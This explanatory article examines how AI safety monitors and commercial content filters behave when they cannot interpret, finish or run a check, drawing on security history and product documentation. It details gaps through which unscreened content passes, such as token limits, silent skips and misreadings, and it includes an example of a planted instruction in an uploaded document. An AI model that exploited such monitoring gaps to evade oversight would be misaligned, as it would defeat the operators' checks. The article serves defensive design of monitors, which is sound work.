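# Should AI monitors refuse inputs they cannot interpret?

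## What does it mean for a monitor to be unable to interpret an input?

An AI monitor is an automated check on an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions. Most monitors are classifiers, which sort each item into categories such as safe and unsafe. Some classifiers are very small programs, while others are language models that read the item and reply with a decision. The AI model that the monitor checks is called the guarded model. When the monitor flags an item, the surrounding software blocks it, attaches a warning or sends it on for closer review.

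This arrangement assumes that the monitor can work out what the item means, and sometimes it cannot. The text may be encoded, disguised, malformed, too long, or in a language that the monitor's builders never trained it on. An input is unreadable if the monitor cannot establish its meaning, whether or not the guarded model can. The guarded model may understand text that its monitor cannot, because the monitor is often the smaller and cheaper of the two.

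### Where a monitor can sit

The simplest place for a monitor is in front of the model it guards, where it checks the user's prompt. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for Guardrails, a software library that developers wrap around their calls to a model, describes two such checks. A "preflight" check finishes before the model starts, while an "input" check runs at the same time as the model, which reduces waiting. Another stage reads the model's answer. The library can also check agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser, before and after each use of a tool.

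A monitor that reads only the prompt or only the answer can lack the context to interpret it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an earlier system that had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Some answers looked innocent or made no sense to the second classifier because it did not have the prompt. The replacement, an exchange classifier, checks the prompt first, then judges the growing answer together with the prompt, batch by batch, as the guarded model writes. Testers trying to break the systems found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the old one and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new system's failure rate was about half the old one's, though two failures are not many to compute a rate from.

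Agents add more places to monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, describes two checks. One scans web pages, files and command output for planted instructions before they reach the agent. The other judges a proposed action before it runs, in place of a person clicking "approve". This second check sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the decision, and removes tool outputs because planted instructions arrive through them.

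A monitor can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from indirect measures that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Some monitors, called activation probes, skip the text and read the numbers inside the guarded model as it runs. They form the bottom layer of the system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), below a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people.

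Whether a monitor can interpret an input therefore depends on what else it has access to. A monitor that has the prompt as well as the output may be able to interpret an answer that a monitor with only the output cannot.

### Four ways a reading can fail

People say that a monitor "couldn't interpret" something in at least four different situations, and the remedies differ.

A monitor's check produces no verdict when it fails with an error, times out, is skipped or returns an answer that the surrounding software cannot parse. For example, a developer might ask a coding assistant to rename a variable, and the monitor's server might take so long to respond that this harmless request is never judged. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding agents, lists the typical causes: ten seconds without a response, a network or login failure,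 a reply in the wrong format, or a decision word that the software does not recognise.

A second possibility is that the check runs properly and reports that it cannot interpret the input. For example, if a customer writes to an English-language shop assistant in Faroese, a language detector inside the monitor might return "unsupported language". This can happen only if someone designed the monitor to report it. A classifier that can output only "allow" or "block" has to give the Faroese message one of those labels.

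A monitor can also misread an input, returning a confident verdict on a text that the guarded model reads differently. For example, a travel assistant that may book trips only in May might receive a request for 05/04/2026. The monitor takes the month first, reads the date as 4 May and allows the request, but the guarded model takes the day first and books 5 April. Neither program hits an error, and the monitor's verdict is correct for the date it read. Security engineers call this a parser differential, and they dealt with it in older systems long before language models.

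*KinyaMed* (2026) records a related failure in a medical tool that sorts patients by urgency in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. An early build fell back on keyword matching whenever no AI model was loaded. On test cases, the matcher caught a small minority of the critical patients and sent most of the others to the routine queue with a confident message. (*KinyaMed* reports this result without figures because nobody preserved the script that produced them.) This is not a parser differential, because the tool guards no second model, but the danger is the same, in that staff have no reason to re-examine a patient whom the software has apparently sorted.

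Finally, a monitor may be able to read the words but lack the context needed to interpret them. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123 on a shared computer. The agent looked up a list earlier that shows whether abc123 belongs to the user or a colleague, but a monitor that never receives tool outputs cannot check it. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier cannot determine whether the agent found such an identifier or made it up. The company accepts this limitation because withholding tool outputs keeps planted instructions away from the classifier.

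Missing context can cause many errors. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 143 actions proposed by three commercial coding agents that went beyond what the user was supposed to have allowed. Of these, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output, so a checker could not have caught them by reading more closely. When the researchers wrote the rules into the requests, the three products' checkers approved between 8% and 26% of out-of-scope actions, down from between 67% and 92%. The rules alone did not help when agents cancelled jobs by identifier. In a separate test with a shared checking procedure, models that knew the rules still approved 60% of the wrong cancellations, but only 4% when they could also see the earlier tool outputs. The benchmark's requests are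 deliberately vague, so 132 out of 143 is not an estimate of the proportion in everyday use.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different kind of test. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the action check with synthetic cases. The main fix afterward was to give the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

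### Failing open and failing closed

A monitor fails open when it lets through an item it cannot judge, and fails closed when it refuses the item. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) gives an example of each for a service that decides whether an agent may make a given tool call. If the service does not answer, the agent's software refuses the call under the setting "closed". Under "open with alert", the software runs the call, but first writes a note to disk recording an ungoverned action.

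tianpan.co's *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes the drawbacks of both choices when a company's outside moderation service breaks down. Failing open leaves the product without a guardrail when something is probably wrong, while failing closed takes the product down too.

Either rule needs a trigger, such as an expired timer or an explicit report of an unsupported language. Misreading and missing context provide no trigger. In the travel example, the monitor returns "allow" on time and in the correct format, so the software passes the booking along. The trip in April would still go through even if an operator set every switch to "closed". A policy of refusing whatever the monitor cannot interpret therefore covers only the failures that the monitor or its software detects. Making missing context detectable may be feasible, since a designer can add an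 answer such as "cannot tell whose job this is". Misreading is harder to detect because the monitor's own reading looks complete.

Even among detectable failures, a rule for broken checks differs from a rule for unreadable content. A server outage affects every request, and retrying a minute later may work. Retrying won't help if the monitor can't read a letter in Faroese, because the problem is in the letter itself. The person who sent it may be hiding something or may simply speak Faroese. An operator could reasonably refuse everything during an outage but send the letter to a human translator.

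Designers do not always make this distinction. *KinyaMed* applies one rule to both cases. If no model is loaded, if the model cannot classify the symptoms or if it runs out of time, the tool records nothing and tells staff to assess the patient by hand. The four conditions in *PolicyGuard* all concern technical faults, so none of them applies if its classifier misunderstands a prompt and returns a well-formed "allow". The error setting in OpenAI's Guardrails library likewise covers only checks that fail to run. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label "fails closed" what a product does with content it cannot interpret.

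People also use the term "fail-safe" in opposite senses. In OpenAI's *Quickstart*, "Fail-Safe Mode" means that when a check cannot run, the system fails open, carrying on as though the check had found nothing. The stricter "Fail-Secure Mode" raises an error instead. *KinyaMed* uses failing "safely" to mean refusing to give an answer.

Older engineering has precedents for both blocking and allowing passage when something goes wrong. If the cable of a railway semaphore snaps, the arm drops to "danger" and trains stop. If a building catches fire, fail-safe doors unlock and anyone can walk through. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST describes *fail safe* as a failure that prevents damage to data, property or life but might compromise security, and *fail secure* as one that preserves the secure state but might cause damage. With a chatbot, it is not obvious whether the damage is the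 interrupted service or the harmful answer. "Fail open" and "fail closed" avoid this ambiguity because they describe only what happens to the item.

### False positives, false negatives and thresholds

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. The counts below, from Yang and colleagues, are for the permission checker in the coding agent Claude Code on the deliberately vague tasks. "Harmful" here means outside what the user was supposed to have allowed.

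| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions outside the user's permission | 11 | 13 (false negatives) | 24 |
| Actions within the user's permission | 19 (false positives) | 33 | 52 |

The false negative rate is 13 out of 24, or 54%, and the false positive rate is 19 out of 52, or 37%. The checker therefore blocked 46% of the actions it should have blocked and 37% of those it should have allowed. In a sample this small, that difference is not enough to show that the checker was distinguishing between the two kinds of action.

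The rates of misses and wrongful blocks can both change a lot without any change in the quality of judgement. Yang and colleagues sent the same requests again with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the checker, and misses dropped from 10 to 1 out of 24. The whole improvement came from failing closed. The model had refused to assess any of the 197 requests that reached the second, more careful stage of checking, and the product blocks any request that doesn't get a verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

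Operators usually trade one error against the other by setting a threshold. Many classifiers score how likely an item is to be harmful, and the threshold is the score at which the system blocks it. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent requests. In their first comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds to produce a tolerable refusal rate of 0.1% on a collection of chatbot conversations.

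Checking doubtful items a second time also changes the balance between false alarms and missed dangers. In Anthropic's account of auto mode, a quick first pass, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 dangerous actions. When a slower pass re-examined what the first had flagged, the false positive rate fell to 0.4%, which cut needless interruptions from about 850 to 40, but the false negative rate rose to 17%. The 17% is a rough estimate because it represents only about nine actions.

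Thresholds work poorly for unreadable input because a classifier will still score text it cannot read. A low score might mean that the classifier recognised the text as harmless, or that it recognised nothing in the text, and no threshold can separate the two cases. Distinguishing them requires a separate measure of whether the monitor could read the text.

### The positions

Those who want a monitor to refuse inputs it cannot interpret argue that missing a harmful input is worse than raising a false alarm. *PolicyGuard* blocks on any error because leaked data cannot be recalled, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. Those who would let the inputs through expect most of them to be innocent. They argue that refusal falls hardest on people who write in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training AI systems, and that it lets any fault in the monitor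 halt the product. Others would avoid the choice by having the system normalise the input, which means rewriting it into one standard form before checking it and passing it on, or escalate it to a stronger monitor or a person. Still others think no single rule can be right, because an unintelligible command to a production database could do more harm than a garbled recipe request. Much of the disagreement is about facts, above all how often unreadable material turns out to be harmful and how much the guarded model can do with text that its monitor cannot interpret.

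## What did computer security learn about content its filters could not read?

Security engineers faced the choice between failing open and failing closed decades before AI monitors existed, and their early advice favours refusal. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* lists eight rules that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder drew up for shared computers. Under one of them, "fail-safe defaults", a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it, rather than allow everything that nobody has thought to forbid.

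Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some items, and those items are safer if access to them is denied. Second, mistakes are easier to notice. When a program that grants permission has a bug, it usually keeps out someone who should get in, and that person complains. A bug in a program that works from a list of exclusions usually lets in someone who should stay out, which may never be noticed.

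Most AI classifiers work by exclusion, looking for signs of harm and passing everything else. When one misses something harmful, the failure can go unnoticed, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975. But they also recognized that refusal can do harm. They counted an intruder preventing legitimate users from using a system as a security breach, alongside stealing or altering information. They also described their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

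Different doors need different defaults. An office exit, like a fire door, may unlock when the power fails so that people can get out, but the lock on a jeweller's stockroom may stay shut because an hour's wait does less harm than losing the stock. *A Contemporary Look* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from coming in but lets people inside get out in an emergency. Whoever fits the lock has to know who will be on each side of the door and how a wrong decision would affect them.

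### When two programs read one message differently

Saltzer and Schroeder focused mainly on who may open a file. A program that inspects content also has to handle parser differentials, where two programs interpret the same input differently, as happened with the travel assistant's date.

Suppose a school canteen takes orders on text forms and doesn't allow pupils to order coffee. A pupil submits a form with two drink lines, milk and then coffee. The program that checks orders keeps the first value when a line appears twice, so it reads milk, approves the order and sends the form to the kitchen unchanged. The kitchen's program keeps the last value, so the pupil gets coffee.

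Both programs work as intended, but the form's designer never specified what two drink lines mean, and the two programmers interpreted them differently. The checker could reject every form with a repeated line, but this would also reject forms from pupils who repeated a line by mistake. Or it could delete the second line and forward the corrected form, so that the kitchen receives only the order the checker approved. Either remedy requires someone to have noticed that repeated lines are ambiguous.

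Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) formally described this kind of disagreement in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* and called it a parse tree differential. A parse tree is the structure a program builds from a message to work out what each part means.

### Rewriting traffic before the monitor reads it

Parser differentials became a serious problem for network monitors, which watch the data flowing into an organisation and raise an alarm when they recognise an attack. Skilled attackers could evade these monitors by exploiting ambiguities in the traffic. In *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001), Handley, Paxson and Kreibich traced these ambiguities to three causes.

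The simplest reason monitors misread traffic was that they were incomplete. Data crosses the internet in packets, which sometimes arrive in pieces, and none of the four commercial monitors that researchers tested in 1998 put the pieces back together correctly. More careful programming can fix that, but not the other two causes. Operating systems treat irregular packets differently because the specifications do not cover every case. Some packets also pass the monitor but never reach their destination, so the monitor may read something the receiver never got. In both situations, the monitor lacks facts about the receiver or the network that further analysis cannot supply.

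Handley and colleagues considered treating ambiguous traffic as an attack in itself, but saw two difficulties. An ambiguity shows only that an attack might be in progress, whereas a monitor that reads the traffic properly can identify which attack it is. Ordinary networks also carry a good deal of strange but harmless traffic, which Paxson had labelled "crud", and crud includes some of the same inconsistencies that an attacker would create. Their paper describes the proportion of crud only as non-negligible. Anyone who proposes that AI monitors refuse unreadable input has to consider that much of it may also be harmless.

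Their solution was a traffic normaliser, a machine that rewrites data before it reaches the monitor or the receiver. If the same stretch of data arrives twice with different contents, the normaliser replaces the later version with the earlier one. The monitor and the receiver then get the same data, so it no longer matters which version each would have kept.

The paper also discusses other approaches. A monitor installed on the receiving computer can determine exactly how that computer interprets its data, but an organisation would need one on every machine and would lose the advantage of watching a whole site from a few points. A monitor could also follow every possible interpretation at once. That works when there are only a few, but the number can double with each ambiguity. In the paper's example, four uncertain letters with two options each produce 16 possible texts. Twenty such letters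 would produce more than a million.

Handley and colleagues went through the packet formats field by field and found 73 normalisations, of which their prototype performed 54. Some discard plainly invalid packets, while others repair them. For example, the internet protocol has a spare bit that must be zero. If a packet has a one in that position, the normaliser resets the bit and lets the packet through. The researchers reasoned that a later version of the protocol might use the bit. Resetting it would then let connections carry on without the new feature, whereas discarding the packets would cut them off.

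### What normalising costs

Rewriting can also damage legitimate traffic. The paper's section on *Normalization Tradeoffs* gives the example of a counter in each packet that limits how many steps the packet may travel. If the counter is low, the monitor cannot tell whether the packet will arrive. The normaliser can resolve this uncertainty by raising the counter, which does not harm most traffic. But it breaks traceroute, a standard tool for diagnosing network faults, which works by sending packets with deliberately low counters. The researchers left such choices to each site and warned that people tend to undervalue the long-term benefit of leaving legitimate traffic unchanged.

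Guarding against missing context can also slow connections. Two computers agree on certain settings when they open a connection, and a normaliser that restarts midway loses its record of them. One setting determines how to interpret a number in every later packet, and Handley and colleagues knew of no fully reliable way to infer it afterwards. Unless the normaliser keeps a record that survives restarts, it can rule out the ambiguity only by stopping all computers from using the setting, which slows fast connections over long distances.

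The prototype needed only moderate computing power. On a PC of a kind that cost under $1,000, it could copy 727,270 packets a second from a sample of real traffic without examining them, and 101,000 a second with every check switched on. The researchers judged this fast enough for a two-way connection of 100 megabits a second, though they inferred it from copying packets within the computer's memory, not from running a live network. The prototype also made 112,308 changes to a sample of 100,000 packets in which they had found nothing unusual. Most of the changes were simple, such as raising the counter, but a system that normalises everything it can will mostly rewrite innocent material.

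A passive monitor that runs short of memory may lose track of traffic, which then flows past unchecked, so the monitor fails open. A normaliser can fail closed by holding the traffic back. But an attacker may then be able to overload it on purpose so that it cuts off the site's legitimate users, which is the denial of use that Saltzer and Schroeder had listed as a security violation. Handley and colleagues proposed triage, in which a normaliser close to its limit drops the connections that are making no progress and keeps serving the others.

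Even a perfect normaliser would leave some ambiguities. In one of the paper's examples, an application receives either the word "robot" or the word "root" from the same packets, depending on a setting inside the application. Both readings are legitimate, so the normaliser cannot choose between them without access to that setting.

### The argument over tolerance

Much of this ambiguity survived because internet software traditionally accepted imperfect messages. The tradition goes back to Jon Postel, who edited the early internet specifications. His 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol advised programs to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they receive. Engineers call this Postel's principle, or the robustness principle.

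The early wording of Postel's robustness principle was narrower than the slogan. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) quotes a companion specification that says a program must accept any packet "that it can interpret" and should not object to technical errors if the meaning is still clear. A 1996 restatement recommends tolerating faulty input but silently discarding it when in doubt. Neither version supports passing along a message whose meaning the receiver cannot establish, so letting unreadable input through a monitor needs a different justification.

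Sassaman and colleagues belong to the language-theoretic security school, and their patch changes one word of the principle, so that programs should be "definite", not liberal, about what they accept. Before writing any code, the designer writes a grammar, a complete set of rules for what counts as a valid message. The program then acts on a message only if the whole message fits the grammar. A LANGSEC page for newcomers gives the school's slogan as "Full Recognition Before Processing!" Programmers usually scatter small checks throughout a program instead, so it starts acting on a message before it has finished validating it.

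This school also wants message formats to be simple, because some formats are so complex that no program can decide in every case whether a message is valid. This problem is undecidable, like the halting problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. More testing therefore cannot make a filter for such a format reliable. Somewhat simpler formats can be fully checked in theory, but the check is so demanding that programmers seldom do it.

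A program can be definite about what it accepts and still tolerate an unknown part, as long as that part cannot change the meaning of the parts the program thinks it understands. If a specification defines four error codes and a fifth turns up, Sassaman and colleagues see no danger in tolerating it, because the code has a fixed length and cannot change how the program interprets the rest of the message. A damaged length field is much worse. The program uses that field to find where the next part ends, so it may misread everything after it.

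In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (published by the Internet Architecture Board as RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi (2023) object to tolerance on different grounds. They grant that software must survive defects and attacks, but they oppose quietly accepting messages that the specification does not provide for. When receivers do this, faulty software appears to work, nobody repairs it, and eventually everyone else has to accommodate the fault. For example, some servers for encrypted connections had a bug that made them disconnect if a client's opening message ended in an empty field. So many of these servers were in use that the makers of client software had to arrange their messages to avoid triggering the bug.

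Thomson and Schinazi recommend what they call virtuous intolerance, which means rejecting the faulty message with a clear error so that the sender's developers find out and fix their software. They acknowledge that strictness can shut out participants by accident and can split a network into camps that no longer communicate. It also depends on people being able to update the software. The board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the advice applies everywhere.

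One of their examples shows that a rule can be too strict for most implementers to follow. Network operators use a system called BGP to announce routes for internet traffic. Its standard once required an operator's equipment to reset the whole session with a neighbour after a single invalid update. Few implementations did so. Many dropped only the affected route and kept the session going, and a later standard adopted this practice, with precise rules for different errors. This still blocked the unreadable part but did much less damage than a reset.

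Virtuous intolerance works because a refusal reaches a developer who can correct the fault. Someone who writes to a shop assistant in Faroese has made no error to correct. Thomson and Schinazi themselves accept that flexibility may be worthwhile where people supply the input, and cite HTML, the language of web pages, which non-experts write by hand.

### Settings for content that a filter cannot inspect

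Companies that sell filters serve customers with different needs. A mail filter cannot read a locked attachment without the password, and the attachment might contain malicious software or a payslip locked to protect an employee's privacy. A web firewall, which screens requests before they reach a website, has similar trouble with requests that are malformed or too long to inspect in full.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lets customers choose what its web firewall does when it cannot parse a request written in JSON, a common format for structured data. The firewall can inspect the request as plain text, treat it as matching the customer's rule, or treat it as not matching. Treating it as a match refuses the request if the rule blocks matching requests, but lets it through if the rule allows them.

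If a customer doesn't choose a fallback for JSON that fails to parse, the AWS firewall rule examines only the part of the request before the first parsing failure. AWS also cautions that its parser does not fully validate JSON, so it may succeed on an invalid request, in which case the customer's chosen fallback never takes effect. Similarly, if an AI monitor misreads an input instead of flagging it as uninterpretable, a fallback for uninterpretable inputs never takes effect.

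Length limits require a similar choice. The firewall can inspect at most the first 8,192 bytes of a request's cookies, the small pieces of data that a browser returns to a site, and at most the first 200 cookies. When a request exceeds either limit, AWS lets users inspect only the part within the limits or treat the whole request as a match without evaluating it. Length is one of the easier cases to write a rule for because the firewall can detect that it has not inspected everything.

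### Official guidance and its limits

Current guidance mostly advises against failing open. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the fault as falling back, after an error, to a state less secure than other available options. According to the entry, designers usually do this to keep a product working and hold down support costs. Its example is a network switch, which normally sends data only to the intended recipient but may broadcast to everyone, including an eavesdropper, when its address table overflows. The suggested remedy is to limit how many entries each connection can add, so that the other connections keep working. As with BGP, containing the failure avoids having to choose between exposing all the traffic and stopping it.

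The OWASP foundation added a category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to the 2025 edition of its widely used list of the ten main risks to web applications. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) explains that the category covers software that fails to prevent, notice or properly respond to unusual situations. MITRE includes failing open among the weaknesses in this category.

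Both documents are mainly about errors, so they apply most directly to a monitor that produces no verdict. A case from April 2026 comes closer to unreadable content. Websites often recognise logged-in users by a token, which is a small signed file. The technical standard for tokens lets the issuer list extensions that a program must understand before accepting the token. GCVE's *fast-jwt accepts unknown `crit` header extensions* (2026) records that a software library accepted such tokens even when it did not understand the listed extensions. The database classifies this as failing open, although nothing had crashed. Refusal was clearly correct here because the standard required it and the issuer had marked which parts were essential, whereas people who write to a chatbot do not mark which parts of their messages a monitor must understand.

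Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, was moving towards failing open around the time OWASP published its new category. On 18 November 2025, a data file for its classifier of bots (automated visitors) doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that reads it. The software failed, disrupting the company's network for hours (Cloudflare, 2025). On 5 December, a change to the firewall triggered an old programming error. Cloudflare (2025) reported that this affected customers accounting for about 28% of the web traffic it serves, for about 25 minutes. It promised to replace error handling that had wrongly dropped requests.

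Under a procedure Cloudflare had adopted by 2026, a system that cannot read a new configuration file keeps using the last one that worked. If there is no usable old file, the choice depends on whether a reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare decided that it is for the bot classifier, so visitors get through unclassified. This is reasonable for a tool whose failure lets in some unwanted bots. But it is weak support for passing unreadable input in general, because the unreadable file was Cloudflare's own, and no visitor had made it unreadable to get past the classifier.

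### Where the comparison with AI monitors breaks down

Much of this experience applies to AI monitors. An AI monitor and the model it guards read the same material, but the monitor often lacks context that the model has, just as a network monitor lacks facts about the receiving computer. Some of the remedies also have counterparts. An activation probe resembles a monitor installed on the receiving machine, and a developer can normalise text before both the monitor and the model receive it. Like network traffic, people's messages contain plenty of crud, such as typing errors, pasted fragments and sentences that switch language halfway.

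The strict approach of Sassaman and colleagues does not work for ordinary prose, because natural language has no complete grammar that a program can check an input against. A message with a misspelt verb, a Spanish surname and no full stop breaks no rule that would justify rejecting it. Even a perfect grammar checker would help little, since "Do the same as last time, but for the other account" is grammatical but its meaning depends on facts outside the sentence.

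A language model is also a less predictable recipient than an operating system. Handley and colleagues could examine a packet field by field because each field had a documented purpose, and they could find out how different operating systems handled the odd cases. A language model's response to strange text comes from its training. No specification lists the possible interpretations, and a new version of the model may respond differently, so a monitor's builders cannot compile a complete list of ambiguities to remove. Without a grammar to provide a definite test, they have to estimate whether the monitor has understood the text, and they will sometimes wrongly conclude that it has or that it hasn't.

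Some of the material AI systems handle has a grammar, such as file formats and the structured calls that agents make to their tools, and strict checking suits it well. If an agent's call to a booking tool contains two different dates in a field that should hold one, the software can reject it without guessing which date the tool would use. The agent receives an error message and can send a corrected call within seconds, so the refusal causes little disruption.

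## What do deployed AI filters do when a check fails or is skipped?

When a check returns no verdict, some commercial AI filters let the request through and leave a note in the reply, which the developer may not look for. Others block the request and report an error.

Five products show the range. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on its cloud service, Azure, and runs prompts and answers through a content filter. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains what happens when that filter does not run. OpenAI's Guardrails library runs inside the developer's own program. Google Cloud's Model Armor is a screening service that works with any company's models. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes an application's requests on to many different models. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* explains how the gateway can have Model Armor check those requests first. The data company Databricks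 has a gateway with its own checks, which it describes in *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*.

Web services return a numeric code for each request, where 200 means success and 400 means the service rejected the request. Two of the products below measure text in tokens, the fragments that language models split text into. A token is about four characters of English.

| Product and date of documentation | What triggers the failure | What happens by default | What the caller is told | Can the customer change the default? |
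|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure content filter; Microsoft, April 2026 | The filter is down or too slow | The answer arrives unfiltered | Code 200, with an error entry among the filter results | No documented setting does so, but the application can discard the answer |
| Guardrails 0.2.1, a preview version; OpenAI, early 2026 | A check fails to run | The check counts as "not triggered" | A separate failure flag in the check's result | Yes, strict mode raises an error |
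| Model Armor, called directly; Google Cloud, November 2026 | Text exceeds a filter's token limit, or a file exceeds 4 MB | The filter skips the item | For long text, EXECUTION_SKIPPED and a reason | The application decides what to do about a skip, but the size limits are fixed |
| LiteLLM 1.92.0 or later with Model Armor; LiteLLM, November 2026 | An attachment is too large, undecodable or only a link, or Model Armor returns an error | The gateway blocks the request | Code 400 and the reason | Yes, through two settings |
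| Gateway guardrails, a beta version; Databricks, May 2026 | A check fails, times out or gives an unparseable answer | The gateway blocks the request | An error code and the name of the check | Log mode lets failures through, but it also stops blocking violations |

### Letting the request through

If Azure's filter flags a prompt, the call fails with code 400. If the filter is down or doesn't finish in time, the call still succeeds, but the response includes an error entry with the message "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to look for. A program that checks only whether the call succeeded will treat an unfiltered answer as one that passed the filter.

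Even a careful developer could have trouble with this check, because Microsoft's documentation has given the error two different names. It was "content_filter_result" in November 2025 and "content_filter_results" by April 2026. One of these may be a typo, but a program that looks for the wrong name won't find the error.

Azure's customers can set how severe content must be before the filter blocks it, separately for prompts and answers. With Microsoft's approval, they can also switch the filter off. Neither option makes Azure refuse requests during a filter outage, so customers who want that have to build it into their own applications.

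OpenAI's library also continues by default when a check fails. Its documentation illustrates a failed check with an invalid model name. This is more worrying than an outage, which ends when someone repairs the server, because a misspelt name stays in the settings and the check approves everything until somebody notices.

The library does record when a check fails to run. OpenAI's *Types*, a reference page for programmers, lists separate flags in each result for a violation and for this kind of failure. If the failure flag is set, the result must also include the original error. But the sample code in OpenAI's *Tripwires*, which shows developers how to handle results themselves, tests only the violation flag, so code copied from it won't detect that a check never ran.

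According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Google's platform for building agents also skips the screening and processes the request if Model Armor is unavailable in the region, temporarily unreachable or returning an error. However, the request fails if the customer's screening template does not exist in the region that handles the request.

Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a maker of testing tools for AI applications, warns that an answer with no sign of a block does not prove that any screening took place. It recommends turning on logging and counting skipped checks separately from clean ones. Without that count, a dashboard showing no violations could mean that users behaved well or that the filter was off.

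### How Model Armor came to report skips

Google Cloud's Model Armor originally gave no warning when a text was too long for it. According to the June 2025 documentation, the filter that looks for jailbreaks and planted instructions had a limit of 2,000 tokens, or about three pages. Detection was less accurate for longer texts, "but no error is returned", so a developer could not tell from the reply whether the filter had assessed a text properly.

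Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026) record that on 28 July 2025 Google raised the limit for that filter to 10,000 tokens and introduced a result for skipped detection. When a text was too long, most filters would still report a match if they found malicious content, but if they found none, they would now report a skip instead of a clean result. In September 2025 Google began skipping files and text above 4 MB, and in August 2026 it raised the limit for three of the main filters to 65,536 tokens, or about 100 pages.

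The higher limit makes skips rarer, but the new result is the more important improvement. An application can act if a filter reports that it stopped after three pages, but not if the filter reads 100 pages and doesn't report that it skipped the rest.

Besides length, Google lists server errors and permission problems as reasons for a skip. Until February 2026, Model Armor also skipped any request whose language differed from the one the developer had declared.

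Another kind of skip arose from an attempt to reduce false positives. Since September 2026, customers have been able to list words and phrases that should not count as violations. Google Cloud applies these exclusion rules to only the first half megabyte of a text. If the text is longer, and a filter finds a match that no rule excuses in that first part, the filter returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED because Model Armor cannot confirm that the match would still count as a violation under the rules. An application that treats every skip as a pass would let this text through, even though a filter had found a match.

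Some limits leave part of an input unchecked without producing a skip. Model Armor's filter for malicious links scans only the first 256 web addresses in a text. In a report with 300 links, the filter would not check the last 44, and there would be no token-limit warning because the token limits do not apply to this filter.

### One long document in two applications

Suppose a housing charity runs an assistant that summarises tenants' paperwork. A tenant uploads 150 pages of correspondence, about 100,000 tokens. On page 140, a letter from the landlord contains a line telling any AI model to conclude that the tenant has no case. The charity has switched on two Model Armor filters, one for planted instructions and one for sensitive data such as bank details.

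The sensitive-data filter can handle about 130,000 tokens of English, so it checks the whole bundle and finds nothing. The bundle exceeds the other filter's limit, so that filter screens only part of it, finds nothing there, and returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED.

Model Armor combines these results into one reply. Google Cloud's reference page for the format, *SanitizationResult*, lists only two values for the overall match field, MATCH_FOUND and NO_MATCH_FOUND. Since neither filter matched, the field should read NO_MATCH_FOUND, which the page explains as "input passed all filters". That is wrong here, because one filter never finished. The skip appears in that filter's own entry and in a separate field, here PARTIAL, that shows whether all, some or none of the filters ran.

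The charity's first application tests only for a match:

1. It asks whether the overall field reads MATCH_FOUND.
2. It does not, so the application sends all 150 pages to the model.
3. The application's log records a clean document.

The model now reads the landlord's line without any warning. It may still ignore the instruction, but not because of the filter. If the summary is wrong, charity staff who rely on the log will look for the cause in the wrong place.

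The second application adds one test:

1. It asks whether the overall field reads MATCH_FOUND, and finds that it does not.
2. It asks whether every filter ran, and finds PARTIAL.
3. It looks up the reason, which is that the text exceeded the token limit.
4. It splits the bundle into two parts of 75 pages and submits each one.

Each part has about 50,000 tokens, so the filter can screen page 140, though it could still miss the landlord's line, as any classifier could. The tenant waits a little longer but does not have to do anything.

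Splitting is already a product feature. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many models, reported in its *Changelog* (2026) in April that its guardrails had begun dividing large prompts into chunks and analysing them in parallel. Model Armor also has a real-time mode with no token limit, in which the application sends text as a stream of chunks.

The second application could have refused the bundle, asked the tenant to upload the letters one at a time, or passed the bundle to a member of staff. The third result lets each application make that choice. If the only results are "match" and "no match", the designer of the format makes it for all of them. Reporting long documents as matches would be no better, because the charity would then accuse a tenant of attacking its assistant when they had only uploaded a lot of letters, and its count of attempted attacks would mostly be a count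 of long documents.

### Blocking the request

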